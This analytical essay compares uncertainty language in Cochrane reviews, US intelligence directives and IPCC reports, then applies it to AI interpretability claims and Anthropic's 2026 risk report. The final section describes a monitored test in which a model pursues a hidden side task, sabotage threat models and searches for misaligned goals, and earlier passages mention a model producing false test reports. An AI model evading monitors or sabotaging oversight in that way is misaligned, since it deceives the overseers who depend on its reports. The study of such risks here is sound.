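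Two newer studies avoid this problem by comparing Cochrane reviews with their own later updates, regardless of rating. Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues examined 207 pairs. The odds that low or very low certainty evidence moved up to moderate or high were about twice the odds that moderate or high certainty evidence moved down. But the estimated effects did not systematically grow or shrink when ratings changed. Djulbegovic and colleagues take this as a sign that methods for appraising evidence urgently need work. That may be premature, because only 16 reviews in this comparison moved down, and the confidence interval for those runs from less than half the original estimate to more than double.

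*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues, 2024) looked at 150 reviews and counted how often the effect kept both its direction and its statistical significance. The table shows these results beside the survey's expectations, though the two columns define stability differently.

| Certainty | Minimum chance of stability that people expect (Gartlehner and colleagues) | Same direction and significance after an update (Djulbegovic and colleagues) |
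|---|---|---|
| High | 86% | 93% of 29 reviews |
| Moderate | 61% | 76% of 45 |
| Low | 34% | 65% of 48 |
| Very low | 0% (preset) | 75% of 28 |

In this sample, the high certainty rating was reliable. The three lower ratings were hard to tell apart, and very low did slightly better than low. A doctor could reasonably treat the scale as having two levels, high and everything else.

The 75% for very low certainty doesn't mean that three-quarters of those treatments work, because a result that stays inconclusive also counts as stable. And an updated review normally keeps the old studies, which pull the new estimate towards the old one.

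The reasons behind a rating were more informative than the rating itself. When Djulbegovic and colleagues sorted the reviews by how many limitations the evidence had, such as imprecision or risk of bias, stability fell from 93% with none to 75% with one, 68% with two and 62% with three. The sample is small and the differences may be partly due to chance, but the result is a reason to show decision-makers the limitations as well as the label that summarises them.

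### The equivalent test for mechanistic claims

Checking a tier scheme for mechanistic claims against later results matters more than checking whether graders agree. A release committee wants to know whether a claim will still hold when users type things the researchers never tried, and agreement between graders can't show that.

The design that Gartlehner and colleagues used would suit a count of how many claims in each tier survive re-testing, which is still missing. Organisers would show graders only the original evidence and also ask committee members what survival rates they expect. For the circuit that picks out indirect objects, graders would see the original faithfulness score of 87% but none of the later scores. Language models would make poor graders for old claims, because the later papers are probably in their training data. Grading new claims before they are re-tested would avoid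 this problem.

Interpretability researchers can also retest a finding faster than medical researchers can, and on separate data. A new medical trial can take years, and reviewers then pool its results with those of earlier trials. A second test of a circuit can take days and use entirely new prompts, so its result doesn't rely on the original data. The organisers would have to decide in advance what counts as a finding holding up, including which form of ablation to use. Otherwise, they could choose the definition that makes the scheme look best after seeing the results.

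They would also need more cases than the 17 that reviewers rated high for Gartlehner and colleagues. If 75% of all claims in a tier hold up, a sample of 17 has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way, which could hide the difference between neighbouring tiers. A sample of 72 reduces the margin to 10 points. The lower tiers could supply that many claims, but the validated tier can't yet because it covers only two toy models.

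## Confidence terms in intelligence reports read as probabilities

In March 1951 US intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the planner, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

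In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent describes asking the other members of the board what odds they had each meant by the wording on Yugoslavia. Although they had all approved that wording, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

Kent and his colleague Max Foster then tried to tie words to numbers. They began with 11 expressions but cut them to five because the distinctions were too fine for the evidence they usually had. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. The scale ran down to "almost certainly not" at 7%. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted to ban modifiers such as "serious". Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", objected that this gave language a bogus precision, and Kent gave up on printing the table in every estimate. Wark reports in *The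 Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* that a survey from the same period found general agreement about "probable" but much disagreement about other terms.

### Two scales in the current US standard

Kent's side eventually won. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, now requires analysts to use a fixed list of likelihood terms. The list appears in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203.

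| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Researchers who rounded real forecasts confirmed that sorting probabilities into seven ranges loses some information. But the ranges would have prevented the confusion over Yugoslavia, because Kent would have had to write "likely" and the board member who meant 20% would have objected.

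Analysts can also state their confidence in a judgement, usually as high, moderate or low. This second scale describes the logic behind the judgement, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well the analyst understands the topic. The directive has no table for this scale and doesn't define the three levels.

A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, a US government college for intelligence staff, reports that all the agencies gave most weight to the quality of their sources when rating confidence (ODNI released the paper in 2024). Only some also considered how many assumptions the analyst had made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be deceiving them. The same evidence could therefore be rated "moderate" at one agency and "low" at another. Analysts also seemed to choose "moderate" by default for most reports, so the rating gave readers little information.

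Under the directive, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence. A National Intelligence University paper traces this rule to complaints from senior officials that such sentences were confusing. Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered the separation in 2013 for the most important reports, and the 2015 directive extended it to the rest. The paper concludes that the confusion continued.

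The rule also has a drawback, because a confidence rating in its own sentence is easier to leave out when someone quotes the report. According to teaching material from Saylor Academy, an online education provider, analysts who mention confidence typically do so at the end, since they put the main conclusion first. The material suggests reversing the order, at least in conversation. Someone predicting a football game would first say that the forecast is a low-confidence estimate, then say that the Patriots will very likely win.

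The Defense Intelligence Agency experimented in 1976 with a notation that would have been harder to misread. Analysts gave probabilities as percentages and used letters for their confidence in the sources. The agency dropped the experiment.

### How a judgement can be likely with low confidence

Suppose analysts think there is a 70% chance that a cargo ship is carrying missile parts. They might think so because inspectors have searched 200 similar ships on the same route and found parts on 140 of them. Or they might have only a tip from one informant whose reliability nobody has checked. The ship is "likely" to be carrying parts in both cases, but the analysts should have high confidence in the first case and low confidence in the second. A report on the second case that followed the directive could read: "The ship is likely to be carrying missile parts. We have low confidence in this judgement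 because it rests on one untested informant."

The confidence rating describes how solid the basis for the 70% is. A reader who lowers the 70% to 40% because of a "low confidence" rating counts the informant's unreliability twice, since the analysts should already have allowed for it when they chose 70%. They might have said 95% if they had fully trusted the informant.

Specialists disagree about which combinations of probability and confidence make sense. In an example about two imaginary countries, the National Intelligence University considers it plausible to say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia, but "nonsensical" to say with low confidence that Sylvania will almost certainly invade.

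*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) describes how CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President Bush in 2007 about al-Kibar, a site in Syria where the government was building a nuclear reactor. Hayden's analysts were virtually certain that the reactor belonged to a weapons programme. But they had found no other part of such a programme, such as a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, so Hayden could offer the judgement only with low confidence. Bush replied that his policy of preemption required an imminent threat, which low confidence made hard to demonstrate, and decided not to strike.

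Hayden's briefing makes sense if confidence means how much evidence the analysts could show. Friedman and Zeckhauser compare this to a doctor who says that a patient almost certainly doesn't have a rare disease, simply because it is rare. The doctor is probably right but hasn't run any tests.

### High confidence about Iraqi weapons

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. They judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes and expanding some of them. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme.

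Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that "high confidence" could have meant at least two things. Analysts might have thought the judgement was about 90% likely to be true, or they might have thought it was only 60% likely and used "high confidence" to mean that most of them agreed it was probably true. The two readings could have had very different implications for a decision to go to war, but there was little discussion at the time of which was correct. According to the National Intelligence University, agencies were using confidence levels more and more in those years without clear criteria.

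The judgement's failure alone doesn't prove that the label was wrong, since one in ten judgements at 90% should turn out false. The evidence behind the judgement gives stronger reason to doubt the label. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that most of the estimate's major judgements were either overstated or unsupported by the underlying reporting. *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise* (Broniatowski, 2019) cites the committee's complaint that the estimate failed to "explain the details of the reporting". In 2005 a presidential commission found that the claims about mobile biological weapons plants had come almost entirely from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made them up.

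Analysts based the nuclear judgement on circumstantial evidence, which they interpreted in the light of Saddam Hussein's past behaviour. The evidence included Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. State Department analysts disagreed, and the estimate included their dissent. Michael Morell, later the CIA's deputy director, wrote that the analysts' biggest mistake was that they "did not rigorously ask themselves how confident they were", rather than that they reached the wrong conclusion.

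The Iraq estimate is therefore only partly a case of readers misunderstanding a label. A reader who took "high confidence" to mean strong evidence would have been correct by today's definition but still misled, because the analysts didn't have strong evidence. Better instructions for readers don't help when the writer shouldn't have used the label. A release committee faces the same problem if a research team marks a finding "high confidence" without checking how much of it depends on what the team expected to find.

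Congress responded in 2004 with a law that requires reviewers to check whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty. The first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007.

### Low confidence about the origin of COVID-19

US agencies have disagreed for years about whether the COVID-19 pandemic began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident. By 2023 four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin, with low confidence. The Department of Energy favoured a laboratory accident with low confidence, the FBI favoured one with moderate confidence, and the CIA was undecided. In January 2025 the CIA announced its low-confidence judgement that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, and said that both remained plausible.

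The CIA's conclusion was weak in two ways. "More likely" is compatible with a probability of 51%, and "low confidence" means that even that judgment was based on thin or conflicting evidence. Its spokesperson also put the likelihood and the confidence level in one sentence, which analysts are not allowed to do in their reports. Many headlines kept "more likely" or "favours" and left out the confidence level, though the articles below them often included it. Someone who read only the headlines could easily conclude that the CIA had found out where the virus came from.

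Official publications have since left out the qualifier too. The White House's web page *Lab Leak* (2025) is subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19". ODNI issued a press release on 18 June 2026 with declassified documents about how the agencies had made their assessments. The press release's opening sentence describes research in Wuhan as "now widely viewed as the source" of a lab leak that started the pandemic, and gives neither a probability nor a confidence level.

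A press release is not an intelligence assessment, so its wording doesn't show that analysts have become more confident. But a reader can't tell whether the agencies have found better evidence since January 2025 or somebody left out the confidence rating. A safety case can create the same doubt if one version describes a circuit as "causally suggestive" and the next describes it as "the circuit that produces false test reports". Readers will want to know whether anyone ran another experiment in between.

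### Three meanings of confidence

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that "confidence" mixes up three things that a decision-maker needs to know separately:

- **Reliability of the available evidence**: how far the judgement depends on evidence and how far on what the analyst believed beforehand.
- **Range of reasonable opinion**: how widely informed people could differ about the right probability.
- **Responsiveness to new information**: how much the analyst's estimate might change with further study.

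Strong evidence and agreement often go together, but not always. Climate scientists can base projections on detailed simulations and still get substantially different results from different models, so the UN's climate panel asks its authors to rate evidence and agreement separately.

The search for Osama bin Laden shows why the range of opinion is worth reporting. In spring 2011, officials debated whether bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, report that estimates ran from 30% or 40% to 95%, and that President Obama found the discussion confusing. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95% and Morell said 60%. When Obama asked why they differed, Morell explained that the counterterrorism staff trusted their methods after a series of successes, while his own experience with Iraq had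 made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Obama could then judge which experience was the better guide. He would have learned much less if both had said "likely, with moderate confidence".

In standard decision theory, someone who must act immediately should treat a shaky 70% estimate the same as a solid one. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept this but add that many people think it wrong for a government to cause harm without evidence it can present. Bush's reluctance to bomb al-Kibar fits that view. Courts apply a similar principle when they exclude hearsay, even if it would help the jury guess correctly.

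If the decision can wait, responsiveness to new information matters even in standard decision theory. Suppose that a second informant, who has been aboard the cargo ship, will report tomorrow. If she confirms the tip, the analysts will raise their estimate to 95%, and if she denies it, they will lower it to 20%. Today's estimate has to equal the average of tomorrow's possible estimates, weighted by their chances, or the analysts should already have changed it. They must therefore expect her to confirm the tip with a probability of two in three:

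(2/3 × 95%) + (1/3 × 20%) = 70%.

The navy should probably wait if the ship will still be within reach tomorrow. But if the 70% came from the 200 earlier searches and nobody has more to report, the estimate will still be 70% tomorrow, so waiting won't help.

Friedman and Zeckhauser attribute the decision to raid bin Laden's compound to this difference. When officials first told Obama about the compound in autumn 2010, he asked them to collect more information. By the following spring they had no practical way to collect more, and every delay increased the risk that the people inside would leave. The evidence was still circumstantial and the officials still disagreed, but they would learn little more by waiting. The analysts were more certain about the al-Kibar reactor, yet Bush could wait because it was years away from producing material for a weapon and there were still ways to learn more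 about it. Israel destroyed it in 2007.

The same arithmetic helps to explain the dispute over "almost certainly, with low confidence". If an estimate of 95% has to equal the average of the possible later estimates, the chance that it will have dropped to 50% or lower by any given date is at most 10%. The analyst therefore can't expect a near-certain judgement to change much, even if it rests on very little evidence, as Hayden's did. The National Intelligence University's objection is nearly right if confidence means responsiveness, but wrong if it means the reliability of the evidence.

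Responsiveness would make a poor definition of "confidence" on its own. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of estimating the chance that the US and China will go to war by 2030. Any estimate is largely speculation, but more study probably wouldn't change it much, so by this definition the analyst would have high confidence in it. Most readers would take "high confidence" to mean that the evidence is strong. Responsiveness also depends on how much time and money someone is willing to spend on finding out more. An analyst who reports it should therefore say what new information they have in mind and when it could arrive.

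When a mechanistic claim awaits a decisive experiment, researchers could easily state how likely they think it is and how much the result should change that estimate. For example, they might report a 70% probability that the twelve heads in the coding model cause its false test reports, and add that an ablation on new prompts next week should raise that figure to about 95% or lower it to about 20%. This would give the committee a much clearer reason to postpone its decision than the words "low confidence".

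### Experiments with officials and laypeople

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether national security professionals use these distinctions. In August 2016 they surveyed 223 people taking mid-career courses at the National War College in Washington. Most were US military officers, but the group also included civilian officials and foreign officers. Each participant read descriptions of three proposals: a raid to rescue hostages, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist, and restrictions on air travel after a reported plot.

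The researchers randomly varied four details of the hostage scenario: whether analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a certain compound at 60% or 75%, whether they had little or a lot of reliable evidence, whether they disagreed minimally or significantly, and whether they believed that further investigation could substantially change their assessment. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale whether decision-makers should approve the raid, whether they should gather more information first, and whether acting would be ethically problematic or hard to defend in public.

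All four details influenced the answers. Higher probability, less disagreement and a lower chance of revision each had a statistically significant effect on support for acting, while the effect of the amount of reliable evidence was just short of significant (p = 0.06). The chance of revision affected willingness to wait at least twice as much as it affected any other answer.

Average support for waiting shows how participants combined two of the details:

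| | Assessment could change | Assessment unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts disagree minimally | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Participants wanted to wait if more investigation could change the assessment, whether or not the analysts disagreed. Disagreement affected their preference only when more investigation was unlikely to help. This is mostly sensible, although waiting for analysts to agree helps little if they won't learn anything new.

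In a second survey, 1,000 people from an online work platform each made ten political forecasts and rated their confidence in each forecast in all three senses. They gave the same rating for all three only 17% of the time, so a single confidence level would usually have hidden a difference. For Hillary Clinton's chances in the 2016 election, for example, they tended to report that they had plenty of evidence and wouldn't change their minds, but that reasonable people could disagree.

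These results are encouraging, but neither survey tested the labels that intelligence reports use. The War College participants read sentences that spelled out each kind of uncertainty, so none of them had to work out what "low confidence" meant.

Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, tested how experts and laypeople interpret confidence terms in two experiments with 481 and 624 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts in the first. A confidence term should mainly affect how wide a range of probabilities the reader considers plausible. Someone told that an event is "likely" might think of 65–75% if the analyst has high confidence and 50–90% if the analyst has low confidence, with 70% in the middle both times. But the confidence terms moved participants' estimates up or down more than they changed the width of the range. Both experts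 and laypeople largely treated the confidence rating as a second statement of probability, which using separate scales for confidence and probability is supposed to prevent.

Irwin and Mandel also asked participants for a best estimate and for lower and upper bounds on what "likely" and "unlikely" meant, with other tasks in between. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the laypeople gave inconsistent answers. The figure for analysts is rough because a quarter of 41 is only about ten people. Most participants in both groups considered numbers more informative than words. Most laypeople also preferred numbers, while the analysts were about evenly split.

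Printing numerical ranges beside likelihood terms helps readers interpret them as intended. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) re-analyses an experiment in which readers' interpretations came much closer to the official US ranges when the text included them, as in "likely (55–80%)".

The same remedy doesn't seem to work for confidence. In *Probability and confidence*, Duke (2023) ran three experiments, with 275, 796 and 510 people, who read intelligence judgements about military operations abroad. In the first two, some participants saw the probability terms without numbers and others saw them with numerical ranges, which in some versions varied with the analyst's confidence. The ranges helped participants understand the probability terms, but participants still didn't correctly reflect the confidence level in the precision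 of their estimates or in their decisions about the operations.

In the third experiment, participants' approval of the operation followed the confidence level more closely when they were told why the analyst was uncertain. A research team can likewise explain its uncertainty to a release committee by writing "low confidence, because we tested only one set of prompts". The committee then also knows what to ask for next.

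## Climate reports that pair words with probability ranges

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research for governments, uses separate scales for confidence and likelihood, much as US intelligence agencies do, and gives its authors rules for choosing between them. Psychologists have tested the likelihood words on thousands of readers, with and without percentages in the text. These studies provide some of the best evidence on whether numbers help readers understand the words as intended.

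### Rules for choosing a scale

In the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) ask authors to first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. Authors can then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Robust evidence with high agreement gives the most confidence, but the note has no formula for mixed cases, so two teams could assign different confidence levels to the same pair of ratings.

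Likelihood terms describe the probability of an outcome. Authors can base them on statistics, models or expert judgement.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's ranges overlap, unlike those in Directive 203. A 95% chance fits both "likely" and "very likely" on the IPCC's scale, while "likely" in a US intelligence report means at most an 80% chance.

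Authors choose a scale based on how much they know. If they know only the direction of a change or its rough size, they give a confidence level. If they can estimate a probability, they use a likelihood term, but only when their confidence is high or very high. They then don't have to mention confidence. If scientists barely understand the process, authors use neither scale and report only the evidence and agreement. They shouldn't write "about as likely as not" when they mean they don't know.

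The IPCC's 2005 guidance also gave numbers for confidence levels, with "high confidence" meaning about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. Mastrandrea and colleagues later dropped the numbers and told IPCC authors that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". Some risk researchers object because Bayesian statisticians define probability as a person's degree of belief in a claim.

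The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report uses both scales to describe a system of Atlantic currents that carries warm water north. Its 2021 volume on physical science states that this circulation "is very likely to weaken over the 21st century for all emission scenarios", a likelihood statement that means a probability of at least 90%. Two sentences later, the volume makes a confidence statement: "There is medium confidence that there will not be an abrupt collapse before 2100."

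The second sentence uses the other scale and gives no probability. The IPCC's 2007 report called a large abrupt change in these currents this century "very unlikely", which meant a chance below 10%. Readers can't work out how far the estimated chance has moved since then.

### Readings that drift towards 50%

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, four of them slightly altered. Volunteers used a slider to give the probability they thought the authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant. One group saw only the sentences, and another could click to open the IPCC's table of terms. A third group saw the official range next to each term, as in "very likely (greater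 than 90%)", and a fourth saw a narrower range within the official one.

Without numbers in the text, people took the terms to mean probabilities much closer to 50% than intended. The median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers read "very likely" as less than 70%. With ranges in the text, the median fell to 17% for "very unlikely" and 24% for "unlikely". The medians for the high-probability terms changed less, rising from 86% to 90% for "very likely" and from 67% to 70% for "likely".

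Overall, the share of best estimates outside the official ranges fell from 53% to 41% when the sentence included the range. The 53% includes volunteers who could open the table, which itself helped somewhat. For "very likely", 75% of readers without guidance missed the official range, compared with 58% of those with the table and 53% of those who saw a range in the sentence.

Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a second negative, for example that it was very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". Some volunteers may have lost track of the negatives and given a high number. This confusion probably explains little of the result, since Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

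*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger study, published in 2014, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Everyone read eight IPCC sentences. One condition followed the IPCC's practice of giving the ranges in a separate table, and the other put the range beside the word every time. In every sample, people again read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The table below shows the share of estimates that fell within the official range.

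| Term | Separate table only | Range beside the word |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

Putting the range beside the word roughly doubled the share of correct readings for the two extreme terms and made readings more alike across languages. But more than half of the estimates still fell outside the range printed in the sentence. Some people may have given their own opinion about the climate rather than what the authors meant, though the 2009 experiment found no consistent link between people's readings and their attitudes to climate change.

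The scoring also makes readers' errors on the extreme terms look worse than they are. "Very likely" covers only 10 percentage points and "likely" covers 34, so a small error more often counts as a miss for "very likely". Taking "very likely" to mean 88% is also scored as just as wrong as taking it to mean 40%. The medians better show how far off people were.

The effect of this drift on a release decision would depend on the finding. A committee that reads "very unlikely to help an attacker" as a 33% chance of helping one will be too cautious. If it reads "very likely to sabotage its own safety tests" as a 65% chance, it will take a serious warning too lightly.

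### Changing the ranges to suit readers

The IPCC could instead change its definitions to match how people already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) tested this idea for both fields in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. For the climate terms, they worked out the ranges that best fitted what Americans understood four likelihood terms to mean, then applied those ranges to answers from Australia and Britain. Budescu reports that about 40% of these answers matched the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones.

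Part of this gain is automatic, because the new ranges for the extreme terms are wider, so an estimate is more likely to fall within them. Readers also learn less from a wider range. If "very likely" started at 75%, for instance, authors who meant at least 90% would need another way to say so. Budescu would let them print a narrower range, such as "likely (65–75%)", whenever the evidence supports it.

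Some evidence suggests that readers notice the width of a range. In the 2009 experiment, people who saw the narrower ranges thought "very likely" covered 11 percentage points, while those who saw the official ranges thought it covered 23. Authors could therefore use the width of a range to show how precise an estimate is. Duke's experiments with intelligence reports were less encouraging on this point.

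IPCC authors disagreed about how the panel should respond to the 2014 study. Verma, Howgego and Padma quote Shreekant Gupta, who thought the panel should consider it carefully. Another author, N. H. Ravindranath, expected no change because, he said, policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and none had "raised any serious objection". The lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood, since Sherman Kent's colleagues hadn't objected to "serious possibility" either, even though they understood it differently from one another.

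### Authors who mix the two scales

IPCC authors themselves don't always treat the likelihood and confidence scales as separate. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed scientists contributing to the sixth round of reports. Around 200 of them gave the range of probabilities they thought a likelihood term represented when paired with high or medium confidence.

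When the stated confidence level was high, 50% of the scientists' ranges for "likely" and 42% of those for "very unlikely" fell within the official limits. These figures dropped to 18% and 20% when the level was medium. The lower level made the scientists' ranges wider and moved them towards 50%. Irwin and Mandel found something similar among readers of intelligence reports.

The scientists' answers are understandable, since it is natural to doubt a range when the evidence for it is only moderate. The guidance reserves likelihood terms for high-confidence findings to avoid this problem, but authors have not always followed it. Kause and colleagues quote an IPCC sentence that calls a certain amount of warming "very unlikely" and adds "(medium confidence)".

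In interviews about two special reports published in 2019, most authors treated confidence and likelihood as different, but one considered "very confident" and "very likely" practically equivalent. Others disagreed about whether a likelihood term on its own implies high confidence. A team that worked on glaciers wrote "medium confidence" instead of using likelihood terms because its models were relatively simple, but one member admitted that the team hadn't done this consistently.

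The more widely read parts of the reports also contain less detail. In the summaries for policymakers of three special reports from 2018 and 2019, confidence levels made up 79%, 94% and 98% of the uncertainty terms. The chapters often rated evidence and agreement separately, but the summaries almost never did, and they left out nearly all findings with low certainty. Authors said that space was limited and that governments wanted to hear what scientists know rather than what they don't. If a summary for a release committee left out uncertain findings for the same reasons, the committee could take a gap in the research to mean that there is no problem.

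The choice of likelihood word can also affect how strong the science seems. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. Participants thought there was less scientific consensus behind statements that used negative terms such as "unlikely" than behind those that used positive terms such as "a small probability". The IPCC recommends negative terms for improbable outcomes, which may make its findings sound more disputed than they are.

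The choice between positive and negative wording can also affect decisions. In an earlier role-playing experiment, people who read positive terms were less likely than those who read negative terms to skip a precaution that turned out to be necessary, although both sets of terms conveyed about the same probability. A safety team might therefore respond differently to "unlikely to leak passwords" than to "a small chance of leaking passwords".

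### Proposals for simpler scales

The IPCC kept its 2010 guidance for the sixth round of reports for consistency with the fifth. Researchers have since suggested larger changes. One proposal would drop the confidence scale and merge evidence and agreement into five levels of "scientific understanding". This would be simpler, but some authors want to keep evidence and agreement separate. One scientist surveyed by Kause and colleagues did not believe the two could be "squashed into a single confidence statement".

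Another proposal would keep both scales but attach the confidence level to the probability range. For example, authors might have medium confidence that the chance of an event is between 70% and 80%, and high confidence that it is between 50% and 90% (invented figures). They can be more confident in the wider range because it includes the narrower one. This would make clear what "medium confidence" refers to and let a cautious reader plan with the wider range, but readers would have more numbers to take in.

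Plans for the seventh round have so far been modest. The IPCC's *Proposals for Expert Meetings and Workshops for the Seventh Assessment Cycle* (2025) include a workshop on methods of assessment. One of its aims is to recommend how systematic reviews could strengthen existing practices, "including uncertainty assessments". The proposal is mainly about new kinds of evidence and the use of AI, and doesn't include merging or removing a scale.

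### Claims without an estimated range

The experiments support printing a probability range next to a likelihood word, but someone has to estimate the range first. Budescu's readers did better with "very likely (greater than 90%)", and that range was available because the IPCC had already judged the probability to be at least 90%. No one could add a range to the sentence about the collapse of the Atlantic currents in the same way, because "medium confidence" has no official range.

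Tier labels for mechanistic claims have the same problem. A safety team that calls a filter "very likely" to block a certain kind of request can add the percentage it has in mind. But it has no percentage to add when it calls the role of the twelve heads in false test reports "causally suggestive", because nobody has measured how often claims in that tier hold up. Printing "66–100%" anyway would present a guess as a measurement, and readers would probably remember the number better than the label.

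Unless researchers find another way to estimate probabilities for such claims, the IPCC's rule for poorly understood processes is a reasonable fallback. The team would describe the evidence and the agreement separately, for example "limited evidence, from one version of the model and 500 Python tasks; high agreement between two forms of ablation". The committee would still have to judge the probability itself, but it would know the basis for that judgement.

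## Verbal risk levels in Anthropic's risk reports

The IPCC's rule for poorly understood processes is to describe the evidence without giving a probability. Anthropic can't stop there, because it has to decide whether to keep building and releasing AI models. Since February 2026 it has published risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself, and it plans a new report every three to six months. It rates the risk of several kinds of catastrophe in words and uses these ratings to help justify continuing its work.

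### Four ratings and a cost-benefit test

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February is mainly about Claude Opus 4.6, which was then its most capable model.

| Threat | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage: a model tampers with the systems or decisions of an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research: AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power or people lose control | Very low |
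| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic sums this up as "risks are low for each of our priority threat models". It concludes that its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test", because that work keeps the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. The conclusion omits the table's "substantial uncertainty" about novel weapons.

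To weigh risks against benefits, a reader needs to know how low the risks are. Anthropic quantifies the size of one harm, saying it is most concerned about sabotage that could make a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely. But it doesn't give a probability for "low" or "very low" in either its summary or its explanation of the sabotage threat. Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is otherwise 10% (an invented figure), so that successful sabotage would add 5 percentage points. If "very low" means a 0.1% chance of successful sabotage, the expected addition is 1 in 20,000. If it means 2%, the expected addition is 1 in 1,000. Someone could reasonably accept the risk under the first reading but not the second.

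For each risk, Anthropic also assesses both how much its own models add to the risk from other developers and what the total risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The summary table has one rating per threat and doesn't show which assessment the rating refers to.

Some of the evidence behind the risk levels is numerical, but the conclusions drawn from it are stated in words. In one test, researchers told Opus 4.6 to complete a hidden side task while appearing to work only on its main task. It succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic concludes that a model with similar ability and a real hidden goal would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught". That is plausible for a plan that needs five successes in a row, which would have about a 0.02% chance (0.18⁵) if the attempts were independent. But an 18% chance is not small for a plan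 that needs only one success. Anthropic adds that the test isn't strong evidence.

### Where interpretability enters the argument

To support the sabotage rating, Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 has no dangerous coherent goals, meaning harmful aims it would pursue across many situations. Its three main claims are that models trained by its current methods are "relatively unlikely" to have such goals, that an assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of them, and that the model is "very unlikely" to be able to hide them from such an assessment. Anthropic considers none of these sufficient alone, but concludes from all three that the chance of such goals is very low.

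The main discussion of interpretability evidence comes under the third claim. Researchers spent several person-weeks investigating the model's internals by hand and with partly automated tools. Anthropic refers readers to the system card, a technical document it publishes with each model, for the findings. It judges it "likely, though not certain" that the investigation would have caught coherent misaligned goals that are active in many contexts. It doesn't consider the investigation likely to have caught misalignment that appears only in contexts the researchers didn't study.

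This judgement is more useful than a tier label because it describes what the search could have missed. How much it should reassure a reader depends on what probability "likely" stands for. Suppose there was a 5% chance of coherent misaligned goals before the search. If the search catches such goals 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If it catches them 55% of the time, the chance falls only to about 2.3%. Both detection rates count as "likely" in a US intelligence report. The chance of misalignment limited to certain contexts would fall much less, because the search would probably miss it.

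Anthropic gives this evidence a modest role. It says it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive assessment by studying the model alone, and compares this with the position of neuroscientists, who can't yet rule out that a person is being deceptive. The interpretability work is one of seven lines of support for the third claim. Others include the model's mistakes on complex tasks and exercises in which auditors looked for flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. A reader who ignored the interpretability work would probably reach the same rating.

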